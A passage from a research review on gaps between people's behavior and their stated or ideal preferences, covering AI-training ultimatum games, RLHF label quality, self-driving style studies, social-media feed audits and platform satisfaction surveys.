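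In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half of them supposedly from other participants and half from an AI. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and anything below $4 was classed as unfair. The researchers told about half of the participants that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session. On every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam with a note that the offer was being used to train AI.

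The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, but not more fair ones. The paper's text gives test statistics instead of percentages, and these imply a modest difference of about 0.36 standard deviations in how often the two groups accepted unfair offers.

These participants might have been trying to get better offers for themselves. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 335 people and told one group that only other people would face the AI. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as the people who expected to face the AI themselves. Both groups differed from the control group by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, a larger difference than in the first experiment.

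Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the shift toward fairness in five experiments. They also invited people back and told them their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained an AI before still rejected unfair offers more often. The researchers conclude that the behavior had become a habit, though people may also have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier choices.

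Why people changed their behavior is less clear. Kool says in a Washington University in St. Louis announcement, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all, and that the team didn't ask about their motives. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested this in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* by having people train an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. A calculating person would accept unfair offers, to earn money now and teach the AI to accept low offers later. People rejected them instead, which suggests they were reacting intuitively to unfairness more than planning ahead.

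The control group in the 2023 experiments didn't see the webcam picture. A picture of a camera may make people feel watched whether or not an AI is learning from them, so the participants who saw it may have been trying to look good rather than to teach the AI. Showing everyone the picture, but with different captions, would separate the two motives.

The stakes were also tiny. The researchers paid 5 percent of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, and that their result might not hold for larger sums.

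The experiments complicate the payment studies' advice for developers. Convincing people that their answers matter is supposed to make survey answers more realistic, but here, telling people that their choices would affect an AI changed those choices. Whether that is an error depends on what the AI is for. A system that predicts which offers people accept would learn the wrong threshold, but a system that makes offers to strangers might benefit from learning what people think is fair.

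### Clicks as messages to an algorithm

Engagement signals can also be partly strategic. In an online experiment with a music recommender, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that people changed their behavior when they thought it would get them better recommendations. Older participants did so too, though one might expect them to be naive about algorithms. In a survey afterward, about 47 percent of all participants clearly reported changing their behavior this way on the platforms they normally use, 28 percent said they did not, and the rest gave ambiguous answers.

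Some users wanted to help the algorithm, and others wanted to hide things from it. A listener who skips a song she enjoys so that the service won't keep recommending similar ones is making an aspirational evaluation with a click. A platform that counts the skip as dislike misreads her taste but may still give her the recommendations she wants. So a developer can't assume that behavior is candid just because it isn't an answer to a question.

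### Preference labels for language models

No published study seems to directly measure social desirability bias in the human preference labels used to train language models. In the closest work, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine whether the labels express preferences at all. They argue that annotators sometimes have no opinion and answer because the task requires it, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever is salient. They checked two datasets for annotators who gave inconsistent ratings. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

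Inconsistent answers are a warning about label quality, but they don't reveal whether annotators are answering to look good. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it stays stable over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, fits with related attitudes and predicts what the person does. An annotator who always picks the reply that a good person would pick could pass the first three tests. Only comparing her answers with her behavior would reveal the difference, and preference datasets rarely record whether annotators choose the same kind of reply for themselves. Removing inconsistent annotators could even increase the share who consistently answer to look good.

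A developer could measure social desirability bias by splitting annotators into three groups. The first would rate replies under their own names, the second would rate them anonymously, and the third would choose the kind of reply their own assistant would give them for the next month. If annotators strongly preferred candid replies under their own names but preferred less candid ones when choosing for themselves, the developer would know that ordinary labels overstate the demand for candor. If all three groups chose alike, social desirability would be a poor explanation for the gap between instructions and thumbs ratings.

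### Whether such answers express real values

Someone might object that answers given to look good are still evidence of values. Asking for candor makes the woman look good only if people admire candor, and she may admire it herself. The people who rejected unfair offers gave up a small amount of real money for the benefit of strangers. Anyone who discards their choices as biased is assuming that people's real preferences are the selfish ones.

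The objection is right about what a community values but weaker as a claim about the individual. An answer shaped for an audience shows what the speaker thinks the audience approves of, which may be useful to a developer writing general rules for an assistant. But if the woman asks for candor only to impress others, an assistant that criticizes her after every quarrel serves neither her wishes nor her own values.

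Some evidence could distinguish these possibilities. The table lists what we would expect to see if she prefers flattery and is pretending otherwise, to others or to herself, and what we would expect if she values candor but gives in when she is upset.

| Evidence | Posing for others | Posing for herself | Values candor but gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answer on a calm day | Flattery | Candor | Candor |
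| Private choice on a calm day that decides her next reply | Flattery | Probably flattery, with an excuse | Candor |
| Her view later, after taking the flattering reply | Content | Content, or denies that it was flattery | Regret |

The private choice is the most useful test because no one is watching and her answer has consequences. It should also be free, because a naive person who values candor might see no need to pay for a commitment, and a developer could wrongly conclude from her refusal that she was posing.

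The Amsterdam snack experiment came close to this test, because people thought their advance choices would count. They chose in front of a researcher, so some may have picked fruit to look healthy. But a researcher was also present a week later, when most of the fruit choosers switched, so being watched can't by itself explain the change.

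## Driving-simulator and robot studies of own and preferred behavior

Engineers who train a self-driving car on a commuter's ordinary driving often take for granted that she drives the way she wants to be driven. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, still introduce a method for personalized driving with the claim that people would expect a self-driving car to closely resemble their own habits. Researchers can test the assumption, because they can record how a person drives and then let her ride in a copy of it. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) did this with 15 students in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*

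### Riding in a copy of one's own driving

In the first session, each student drove for 15 to 20 minutes on a simulated 9.6-mile track with 14 traffic situations, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. In a later session, each student rode as a passenger in an autonomous car that drove through four test situations in four styles. One style was the student's own recorded driving, and another was a different participant's. The researchers had created the other two styles, one aggressive and one defensive, by demonstration.

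The students didn't know that any of the rides copied their own driving. The researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the rides and smoothed the steering on the expressway, because people in a pilot study had recognized their own driving by quirks such as braking too early.

Basu and colleagues measured how defensively each student drove. They used the distances and time gaps to other cars for lane changes, and measures such as how early the driver braked and how fast the car turned for turns. They put these measures on a common scale and averaged them into a score, where zero is roughly the average student and higher scores are more defensive. After riding in all four styles, the students rated each one for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers counted the style rated highest for everyday use as the preferred one.

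Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one situation. Overall, the preferred styles were significantly more defensive than the students' own. But the test treated about 60 choices by 15 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The difference also varied between situations.

| Situation | Score of the "defensive" car | Preferred style compared with own |
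|---|---|---|
| Pass a slowing car, then merge back | −0.22 | More aggressive on average, not significant |
| Pass a slow car while another approaches fast, then merge into steady traffic | 1.33 | More defensive, significant |
| Stop at a light, then turn left | 0.77 | More defensive, significant |
| Turn right on green without stopping | 0.72 | No significant difference |

Basu and colleagues conclude that preferences depend on the situation. The reversal in the first situation may be due more to the driving styles on offer, because the "defensive" car was slightly more aggressive there than the average student. A cautious student who chose it over her own driving would count as wanting more aggression. One student complained that a ride left a lot of room, "more than I would have probably", although it was a copy of that student's own driving.

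### What people believe about their own driving

In each situation, between 80 and 93 percent of the students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. The defensiveness of their preferred style and of the style they believed to be theirs had a correlation of 0.86. But between 46 and 67 percent failed to identify their actual driving, compared with about 75 percent expected from guessing among four styles. The correlation between believed and actual defensiveness was only 0.40. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

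The students rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so the correlation of 0.86 might also have arisen because those who enjoyed a ride concluded that it must be like their own driving. Researchers could test the direction of the effect by telling half of the participants that a particular ride copies their own driving. If those participants like the ride more than the others do, the belief affects the preference.

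### What a robot learns from demonstrations alone

Suppose the commuter leaves a one-second gap behind the car ahead, believes she leaves two seconds, and wants a self-driving car to leave two. A system that learns only from her driving will infer that she likes a one-second gap. Correcting for present bias would help only if she drives so close because she is impatient.

If she knew that she followed other cars more closely than she likes as a passenger, she could ask for a more cautious version of her own style, and the manufacturer could give her a dial to adjust it. But she is mistaken about how she drives, so when the manufacturer asks whether the car should drive like her, she says yes, and it follows one second behind the car ahead. Her instruction and her demonstrations seem to agree, so the manufacturer has no reason to look further. By contrast, the company whose user asked for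 candor and then rewarded flattery could at least see the conflict in its records.

Basu and colleagues suggest that people might not be able to demonstrate the driving they want, but *PersonaDrive* (2026) shows that they can at least change their style on request. Its participants drove the same simulated routes under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions, and their speed while moving was 90 percent higher on the aggressive drives than on the conservative ones. The manufacturer could therefore ask the commuter to show how she wants to be driven, but if she thinks she already drives that way, she will drive as usual.

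It would be safer to let a person ride in a car that drives in several styles and rate each one. *Drive My Way* (2026) presents a system that combines a person's long-term preferences with short-term instructions to drive more cautiously or aggressively. To test how the system responds to instructions, evaluators watched short video clips and scored comfort and safety. Their scores can show whether the car follows an instruction, but people may judge a ride differently when they are in the car.

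### Control, trust and motion

A driver who becomes a passenger gives up control, has to trust a machine, and feels the car move without having caused the movement. Any of these changes might make her want a gentler ride. Basu and colleagues' design rules out only felt motion as a reason the students preferred defensive driving, because the simulator stayed still in both sessions.

Every ride took away the students' control and put a machine in charge, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Basu and colleagues connect their result to an earlier finding that people prefer lower speeds when they aren't in control. People can also want control without distrusting the machine. In the survey reported in *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), one participant felt safe in the automated car but still preferred to take over.

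Giving up control of the car might also explain some of the students' mistakes about how they drive. If a one-second gap looks shorter to a passenger than to a driver, they may have misjudged the ride rather than themselves. But people also describe their driving imprecisely when they haven't been passengers. In *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (Haselberger, Schick and Müller, 2024), 62 Germans filled in a questionnaire about their driving style and then drove a car fitted with sensors on real roads. Their answers correlated only modestly with the measurements. The questionnaire also covers traits such as anger and anxiety, though, so even accurate answers might not have matched the measurements closely.

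The evidence on trust comes mainly from surveys. For *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. They scored each answer as 0 for cautious, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for aggressive. The average score was 0.48 for people's own driving and 0.38 for the car.

Among those who trusted or somewhat trusted the technology, the two scores didn't differ significantly. Nojoumian concludes from this, in Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021), that these people would want a car that matched their own driving. That conclusion is too strong, because a real difference can easily fail to reach significance in a smaller group.

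Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, give a more precise estimate. They had 103 people read short scenarios and say how fast they would drive and how fast they would want a partly automated car to drive. On average, people wanted the car to go about 3 km/h slower than they would. The gap depended on how much they trusted automated cars, on a scale from 1 to 5:

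$$\text{car's speed} - \text{own speed} = -9.83 + 2.01 \times \text{trust}$$

People with the least trust would therefore want the car to go about 8 km/h slower than they drive themselves, and people with the most trust would want it to go at almost their own speed. This fits the idea that distrust causes the preference for caution, but trust accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation in the gap. The researchers also didn't change anyone's trust to test whether their preferred speed changed. Some people may be cautious in general, and so both distrust the car and want it to go slowly.

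Both answers in each survey are self-reports, so the surveys compare the driving people want with the driving they believe they do. Nobody measured how the respondents actually drove. The commuter would answer "two seconds" to both questions, and the researchers would record that she wants a car that drives like her. So even if trusting people give matching answers, a manufacturer shouldn't conclude that it can copy their actual driving.

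### Newer simulator studies

In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), 42 people took part in a motion simulator study. Ten dropped out with motion sickness, so the results come from the other 32. Participants steered along a winding rural road while the simulator controlled the speed, and the researchers secretly recorded their steering. Participants then rode in a replay of their own steering and in three computer-steered styles. The passive style, which accelerated gently and moved away from oncoming trucks, got an average comfort rating of 8.4 out of 10. A style that kept to the center of the lane got 7.9, the replay 7.1 and a sporty style 5.8.

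Only 18 percent of participants clearly recognized the replay as their own driving, and 23 percent saw no similarity. People can therefore fail to recognize their own driving, and rate it below a more passive style, in a moving simulator as well as a stationary one. But the replay also reproduced any clumsy steering in the unfamiliar simulator, while software steered the other rides, so participants may have disliked their own wobbles without wanting a different driving style.

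Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, largely avoided this problem by fitting a model to each person's highway driving and letting software handle the details of steering and speed. Each of the 24 participants rode in an imitation of their own style, a more cautious version and a more aggressive one. More than a quarter preferred the cautious version and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one, so making every car more cautious than its owner wouldn't suit everyone. Participants trusted a car more if it seemed to drive like them, but the correlation was only 0.16, which is much weaker support for the importance of self-image than Basu and colleagues' 0.86, though the two figures compare different things.

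Some people seem to know that they drive more aggressively than they like to be driven. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) asked 24 people to rate several styles on how comfortable they were and how "natural", meaning close to the person's own driving. The 11 people who scored higher on a test of thrill-seeking rated an aggressive style about as natural as a defensive one but less comfortable. A dial for setting the driving style would be enough for these people if they are right about themselves. The researchers didn't compare the ratings with how the participants actually drove.

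A car that learns from demonstrations can also drive too slowly. Peng and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems in which drivers aged 25 to 35 preferred replays of their own driving, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster style. Delmas and colleagues describe the older drivers' own driving as affected by age. A car that copied their driving might needlessly imitate their slower reactions.

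Passengers may also care about other things more than driving style. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers preferred a system that changed lanes quite differently from how they did, apparently because they didn't have to intervene.

### Robots in homes and workshops

Driving seems to be the only case that researchers have studied well. Comparable work on household or assistive robots may exist, but the closest studies take people's preferences from a single source and don't compare their habits with their later judgments.

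Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, used demonstrations of a simple task to learn how much each person minded physical and mental effort, then used this to predict the person's next steps in building a model airplane. A robot that assists someone doing the work herself should learn her habits. But if the robot builds the airplane alone, she may no longer care about an order of steps she chose to save her own effort.

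Other researchers started from judgments or choices. *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024) draws on interviews in which five people each said what they would want a robot to do in 74 to 85 household tasks. In *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (2024), Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues tested their method on simulated choices between ways of rearranging objects. Neither approach can show whether people would be happy with a robot that copied their habits.

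Researchers could adapt Basu and colleagues' experiment by recording how people load a dishwasher. A robot would later load it in each person's own way and in several other ways. Without being told which was which, each person would say which way they preferred and which they thought was their own. Loading a dishwasher badly isn't dangerous, so if people preferred a way other than their own, fear of an accident couldn't be the reason.

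## Outside audits and field experiments on social media feeds

A social media feed partly reflects its users' habits, because the platform ranks posts by predicting which ones people will click, share or linger on. Researchers outside the companies can therefore show people a feed based on their behavior and ask whether they want it, as Basu and colleagues did with cars. They can also change the feed and see what people do.

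### Twitter users rate what the algorithm picked

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They had 806 American users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, covering the page so that nobody could read ahead. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read these roughly twenty tweets in random order and reported, for each one, what emotions the author expressed, what they felt themselves and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

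The chronological tweets serve as a baseline that accounts for whom users chose to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in any order, so only the difference between the two sets of tweets is attributed to the algorithm. The table gives that difference in standard deviations.

| Algorithm's tweets compared with chronological ones | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
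| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). They made readers slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, since a platform benefits when people come back.

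Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm ranks their feed than when the feed is chronological. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm fits users' behavior better than their stated preferences, particularly in politics. That seems right for political tweets, but across all tweets users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. The evidence on time also concerns only the feed as a whole. The audit compared participants' ratings with a ranking built on engagement, not with their own clicks, so it can't show that the people who disliked a political tweet were the ones who lingered on it.

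These participants judged particular tweets that the platform had picked for them, whereas a general survey about angry political content would mostly have collected opinions about social media. They rated each tweet right after reading it, sometimes while it still annoyed them, so their ratings are closer to in-the-moment reactions than an instruction given days ahead would be.

### The same tweets ranked by stated preference

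Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's feed.

Most of the improvement came from showing fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. This reduced attacks on the user's own party, while attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. Suppose a feed has two tweets that attack a woman's party and two that attack the other party. If she rejects the first two, she sees half as many hostile tweets, but all the remaining ones attack people she already dislikes. Users' feelings about the two parties didn't differ significantly between the new feed and the algorithm's.

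The result suggests that people weren't answering just to look good, because a user who wanted to seem fair-minded would have asked for more posts from the other side and fewer attacks on it.

This drawback might be smaller on a real platform. In the study, each user had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the other side, which greatly reduced hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. Ties are common when there are only three possible answers, so a second criterion can affect the ranking while rarely overriding users' answers. However, the researchers chose this criterion themselves.

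In another respect, the simulation was too favorable because it ranked tweets by answers users had already given. A platform would have to predict those answers for tweets the user hasn't seen.

### Race and religion on Facebook

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, theorize that snap decisions are more prejudiced than slow ones. An algorithm trained on quick behavior should then favor a user's own group more than the user would on reflection. They found that the algorithm did favor people's own group more than their stated preferences did.

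They first tested this in the laboratory. In one experiment, 981 people chose four films from a list, each recommended by a stranger. The researchers randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested a race and gender. People who had plenty of time chose films recommended by someone from their own group 1.4 percentage points more often than other films. For people hurried by a countdown clock, the gap was 3.1 points. In a second experiment, 753 white men showed no significant preference for their own group in either condition, and the estimate was slightly smaller for the hurried men. The researchers then trained recommendation algorithms on the choices. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on hurried choices favored the user's own group by 2.7 places in the ranking, compared with about 1 place for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices. In the second, the gaps were 3.3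 and 1.9 places.

In the Facebook audit, 662 American users shared their screens with an interviewer and rated each post by a person among the first 60 posts in their News Feed, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). Among posts that users wanted to see equally, Facebook ranked those by people of the user's own race 1.2 places higher on average. In India, where the audit compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference among 200 users was 1.1 places. Agan and colleagues detected no bias in either country in People You May Know, the list of suggested friends. This fits the theory, because users say they think harder about whom to befriend than about which posts to react to.

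The comparison between the two lists is weaker than it looks because Agan and colleagues adjusted for how much the user wanted to see each post, but adjusted for how familiar each suggested friend was. They also acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in ways other than how quickly people choose.

Judgment and behavior can be compared more directly in a subsample of 104 users. Of the ten posts these users most wanted to see, 44.7 percent came from their own racial group. The share was 50.5 percent among the first ten posts Facebook showed them and 59.9 percent among the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. The feed itself must account for part of the last figure, since people can react only to posts they see.

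### Why the two audits disagree

Ranking by stated preference would show people more posts from their own political side on Twitter but fewer posts from their own racial group on Facebook. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own party is partly a deliberate preference, while favoring one's own race may be more automatic.

People may also be more willing to admit that they don't want to hear from political opponents than that they skip posts by friends of another race. Agan and colleagues argue against this because participants didn't know what the study was about. They asked 50 participants to guess its purpose, and none mentioned race. So it seems unlikely that participants deliberately hid a racial preference, though people can also hide one from themselves.

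A simpler explanation is that the two studies define groups differently. Tweets were classified by what they said, while Facebook posts were classified by the race of the person who wrote them. Tweets from the other side often attacked the reader's party, but a post from a friend of another race might just be holiday photos, which would not offend the reader. If so, both results could be right, and a platform that switched to stated preferences might become less divided by race and more divided by party.

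### Recommendations tuned to ideal preferences

An audit can show that people rate some posts higher than others, but not how they would feel if they saw more of the posts they rate highly. To find out, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built recommenders in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train models that predicted a new reader's actual and ideal preferences from that reader's reactions to 42 of the articles.

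In the main experiment, 6,488 other people each received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. They were randomly assigned to get the article they were predicted to actually want most (the "actual" recommender), the one they were predicted to ideally want most (the "ideal" recommender), or an arbitrary one. The ideal recommender was more likely to offer personal finance tips, while the actual recommender was more likely to offer a story about a paternity scandal. The table covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the two recommenders picked different articles. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

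| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Time well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article, including those who had turned it down, so the later ratings came from people who had actually read it. The benefits were similar for those who would have skipped it.

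The "better off" ratings may still partly reflect what people think they should say. Someone who thinks she ought to read about her pension may also think she ought to say it did her good. But people didn't praise the article they thought they ought to read on every question, since they said they enjoyed it less. The payments were hypothetical, which usually inflates the amounts people state. The ratings were also collected minutes after a single short article, before anyone could know whether the finance tips had helped.

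The experiment may also understate how much engagement a platform would lose by recommending what people ideally want. When Khambatta and colleagues checked their models on the first group, the "actual" recommender's article scored only about 4 points out of 100 higher than the alternative on what people actually wanted. The "ideal" recommender's article scored about 15 points higher on what they ideally wanted. A platform with years of click data would probably be much better at finding content that tempts people, so it could lose more than 12 percentage points in clicks by giving that content up.

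### Limits that people set on themselves

People can say they want to spend less time on a feed without doing anything about it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave a randomly chosen group a way to act on that wish by letting them set a daily time limit for each app on their phones. The experiment had 1,933 participants, according to the Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026). A new limit took effect the next day, and people usually couldn't override it immediately. As in the snack experiment, they chose in advance, but here the choice restricted what they could do later.

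The limits substantially reduced use, which Allcott and colleagues take as evidence of self-control problems. REDEF's *Economists know how to break your phone addiction* reports a reduction of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants also reported losing less sleep and procrastinating less on their phones, according to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, though they knew which treatment they had received.

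Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, or about 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice what the limits removed, because it is calculated from a model rather than measured directly. The model accounts for habits and for people who are partly unaware of their problem, who would tend to set limits that are too loose. The standard is what people would choose for themselves in advance, and by that standard they want more than two-thirds of their use.

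The experiment also tested for habits by offering some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. They used social media less even after the payments ended. They had heard about the bonus three weeks before it began, so anyone who understood that using an app today makes it harder to resist tomorrow had a reason to start cutting back immediately. But Allcott and colleagues conclude that people pay little attention to how habits form. Such lasting habits are a problem for Agarwal and colleagues' method of judging benefit from return visits.

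### Six months with a different ranking

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new feed rankings with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed and either left it unchanged or applied one of the new rankings. Two rankings moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts that both sides would probably find valuable. The fifth added news from credible sources.

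Averaged over the five rankings, the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent only about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook, 12 seconds less on Reddit, and 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the other preregistered outcomes, including well-being and knowledge of the news, didn't change significantly.

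The researchers designed the five rankings to reduce hostility between the parties, not to give users what they said they wanted, and users' ratings of their own feeds were among the outcomes that got worse. Most of that decline came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The ranking that moved constructive posts up and outrage down reduced hostility about as much as adding news did, without significantly worsening users' reported experience. This fits the Twitter audit, where users rejected tweets from the other side. People seem to dislike political material they didn't ask for, even when it improves relations between the parties, though they may not mind a calmer feed.

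The results on engagement conflict with Khambatta and colleagues' finding that better content gets fewer clicks. Stray and colleagues argue that, because time on X went up, platforms can't all be at the point where any gain for society reduces engagement. Their experiment is more realistic than a choice about one article, and it lasted long enough for people to get used to the change. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Someone who disliked the new feed could have switched to her phone without the researchers seeing it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content, extra time can leave a user no better off, so the 19-second increase on X isn't evidence that people there were more satisfied.

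### Feeds ranked by a user's own values

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let each user decide what a better feed would be. They started from a psychological theory that describes people's priorities with 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and wealth. A language model gives each post a score from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. The rank of post $i$ depends on the sum

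$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{19} w_j v_{ij}$$

where $w_j$ is the user's weight for value $j$ and $v_{ij}$ is the post's score on it. If a user gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3.

In the first study, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw two versions of their own X feed side by side. One was in the platform's order and the other was ranked by a value they held strongly. They had to pick the one with more content reflecting that value, and were right 76 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The rate was 100 percent for care for nature but 47 percent for avoiding upsetting others. In a second study, 250 people used sliders to set how much each value counted in the ranking. They recognized their feeds less often as they combined more values, though the decline leveled off.

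The new rankings had almost nothing in common with the platform's, with an average agreement of 0.06 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Both versions drew on posts that X's algorithm had already selected for the user, so the difference is less dramatic than it sounds. The low agreement also doesn't mean that engagement works against people's values, since a ranking can be unrelated to a value without running counter to it.

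Jahanbakhsh and colleagues show that a platform can turn aspirational evaluations into a ranking that users can tell apart from the usual one, which an ordinary survey of values couldn't establish. But users can recognize that a feed is full of caring posts without wanting to read it every evening, so a longer trial would be needed to show whether they keep their settings. If they could move the sliders at any time, some might turn novelty down in the morning and back up late at night.

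## Platforms' own satisfaction surveys

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users adjust how their feed is ranked, apart from choosing whom to follow. The paper draws on public and leaked documents and a one-day workshop with 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms. Defaults also matter. According to one internal Meta document, only 0.72 percent of people hid their like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35 percent left them hidden when hiding was the default.

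A platform that wants judgments from a wider group has to ask for them. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used short surveys about individual posts or videos.

### From a few answers to a ranking score

YouTube described its method in a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos they rate four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It then trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would respond, and checks the predictions against survey answers held back from training.

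The predictions matter far more than the answers because answers are rare. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The system shows a questionnaire on about 0.5 percent of video views, and users click on fewer than 2 percent of the questionnaires, so it collects less than one answer per 10,000 views.

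The last step is to add the predictions to the ranking score. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give the formula they used at TikTok:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i + \text{other scores}$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the user would give survey answer $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that answer. The other scores include predictions of likes and follows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has two videos for the woman who stays up late. A gossip clip has an engagement score of 0.8 and a 30 percent chance of satisfying her, and a cooking lesson has a score of 0.6 and a 70 percent chance.

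| Weight on predicted satisfaction | Gossip clip | Cooking lesson | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Gossip clip |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.775 | Gossip clip |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Tie |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.30 | Cooking lesson |

At a weight of 0.25, the company could truthfully say it uses satisfaction surveys in its ranking, but she would still see the gossip clip first.

Weak predictions make the problem worse. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they account for about 4 percent of the variation. A well-calibrated model with so little information keeps its predictions close to the average. If it gave the gossip clip a 45 percent chance of satisfying her and the cooking lesson 55 percent, the lesson would rank higher only at a weight above 2.

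### Short tests and long-term use

Companies judge ranking changes largely by whether people keep coming back (retention). *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a paper about Pinterest, explains that they do so because sustained use typically brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions do.

Cunningham and colleagues find strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention compared with a chronological feed. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users mostly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. But the normal feeds in such experiments also use many other signals, so engagement predictions may not account for the whole difference.

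The workshop participants also thought ranking by quality often increases retention in the long run. A quality score is the same for every viewer and might measure how informative a post is or how much it resembles clickbait. Quality and engagement often conflict, particularly in posts about politics and health. The best evidence for a long-run benefit is an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

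Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks. A test that short would probably have favored removing the clickbait rules.

The evidence that surveys improve retention is much thinner. Cunningham and colleagues state in their abstract that asking users what they want to see can increase retention, but they are more cautious in the body of the paper. Several platforms reported that predictions from at least one of their surveys correlated with long-term retention, but other surveys showed no correlation, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no "clear public evidence" on the question. A correlation also wouldn't show that ranking by the survey brings people back, since people who already like a platform may both rate its videos highly and return more often.

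### YouTube's valued watch time

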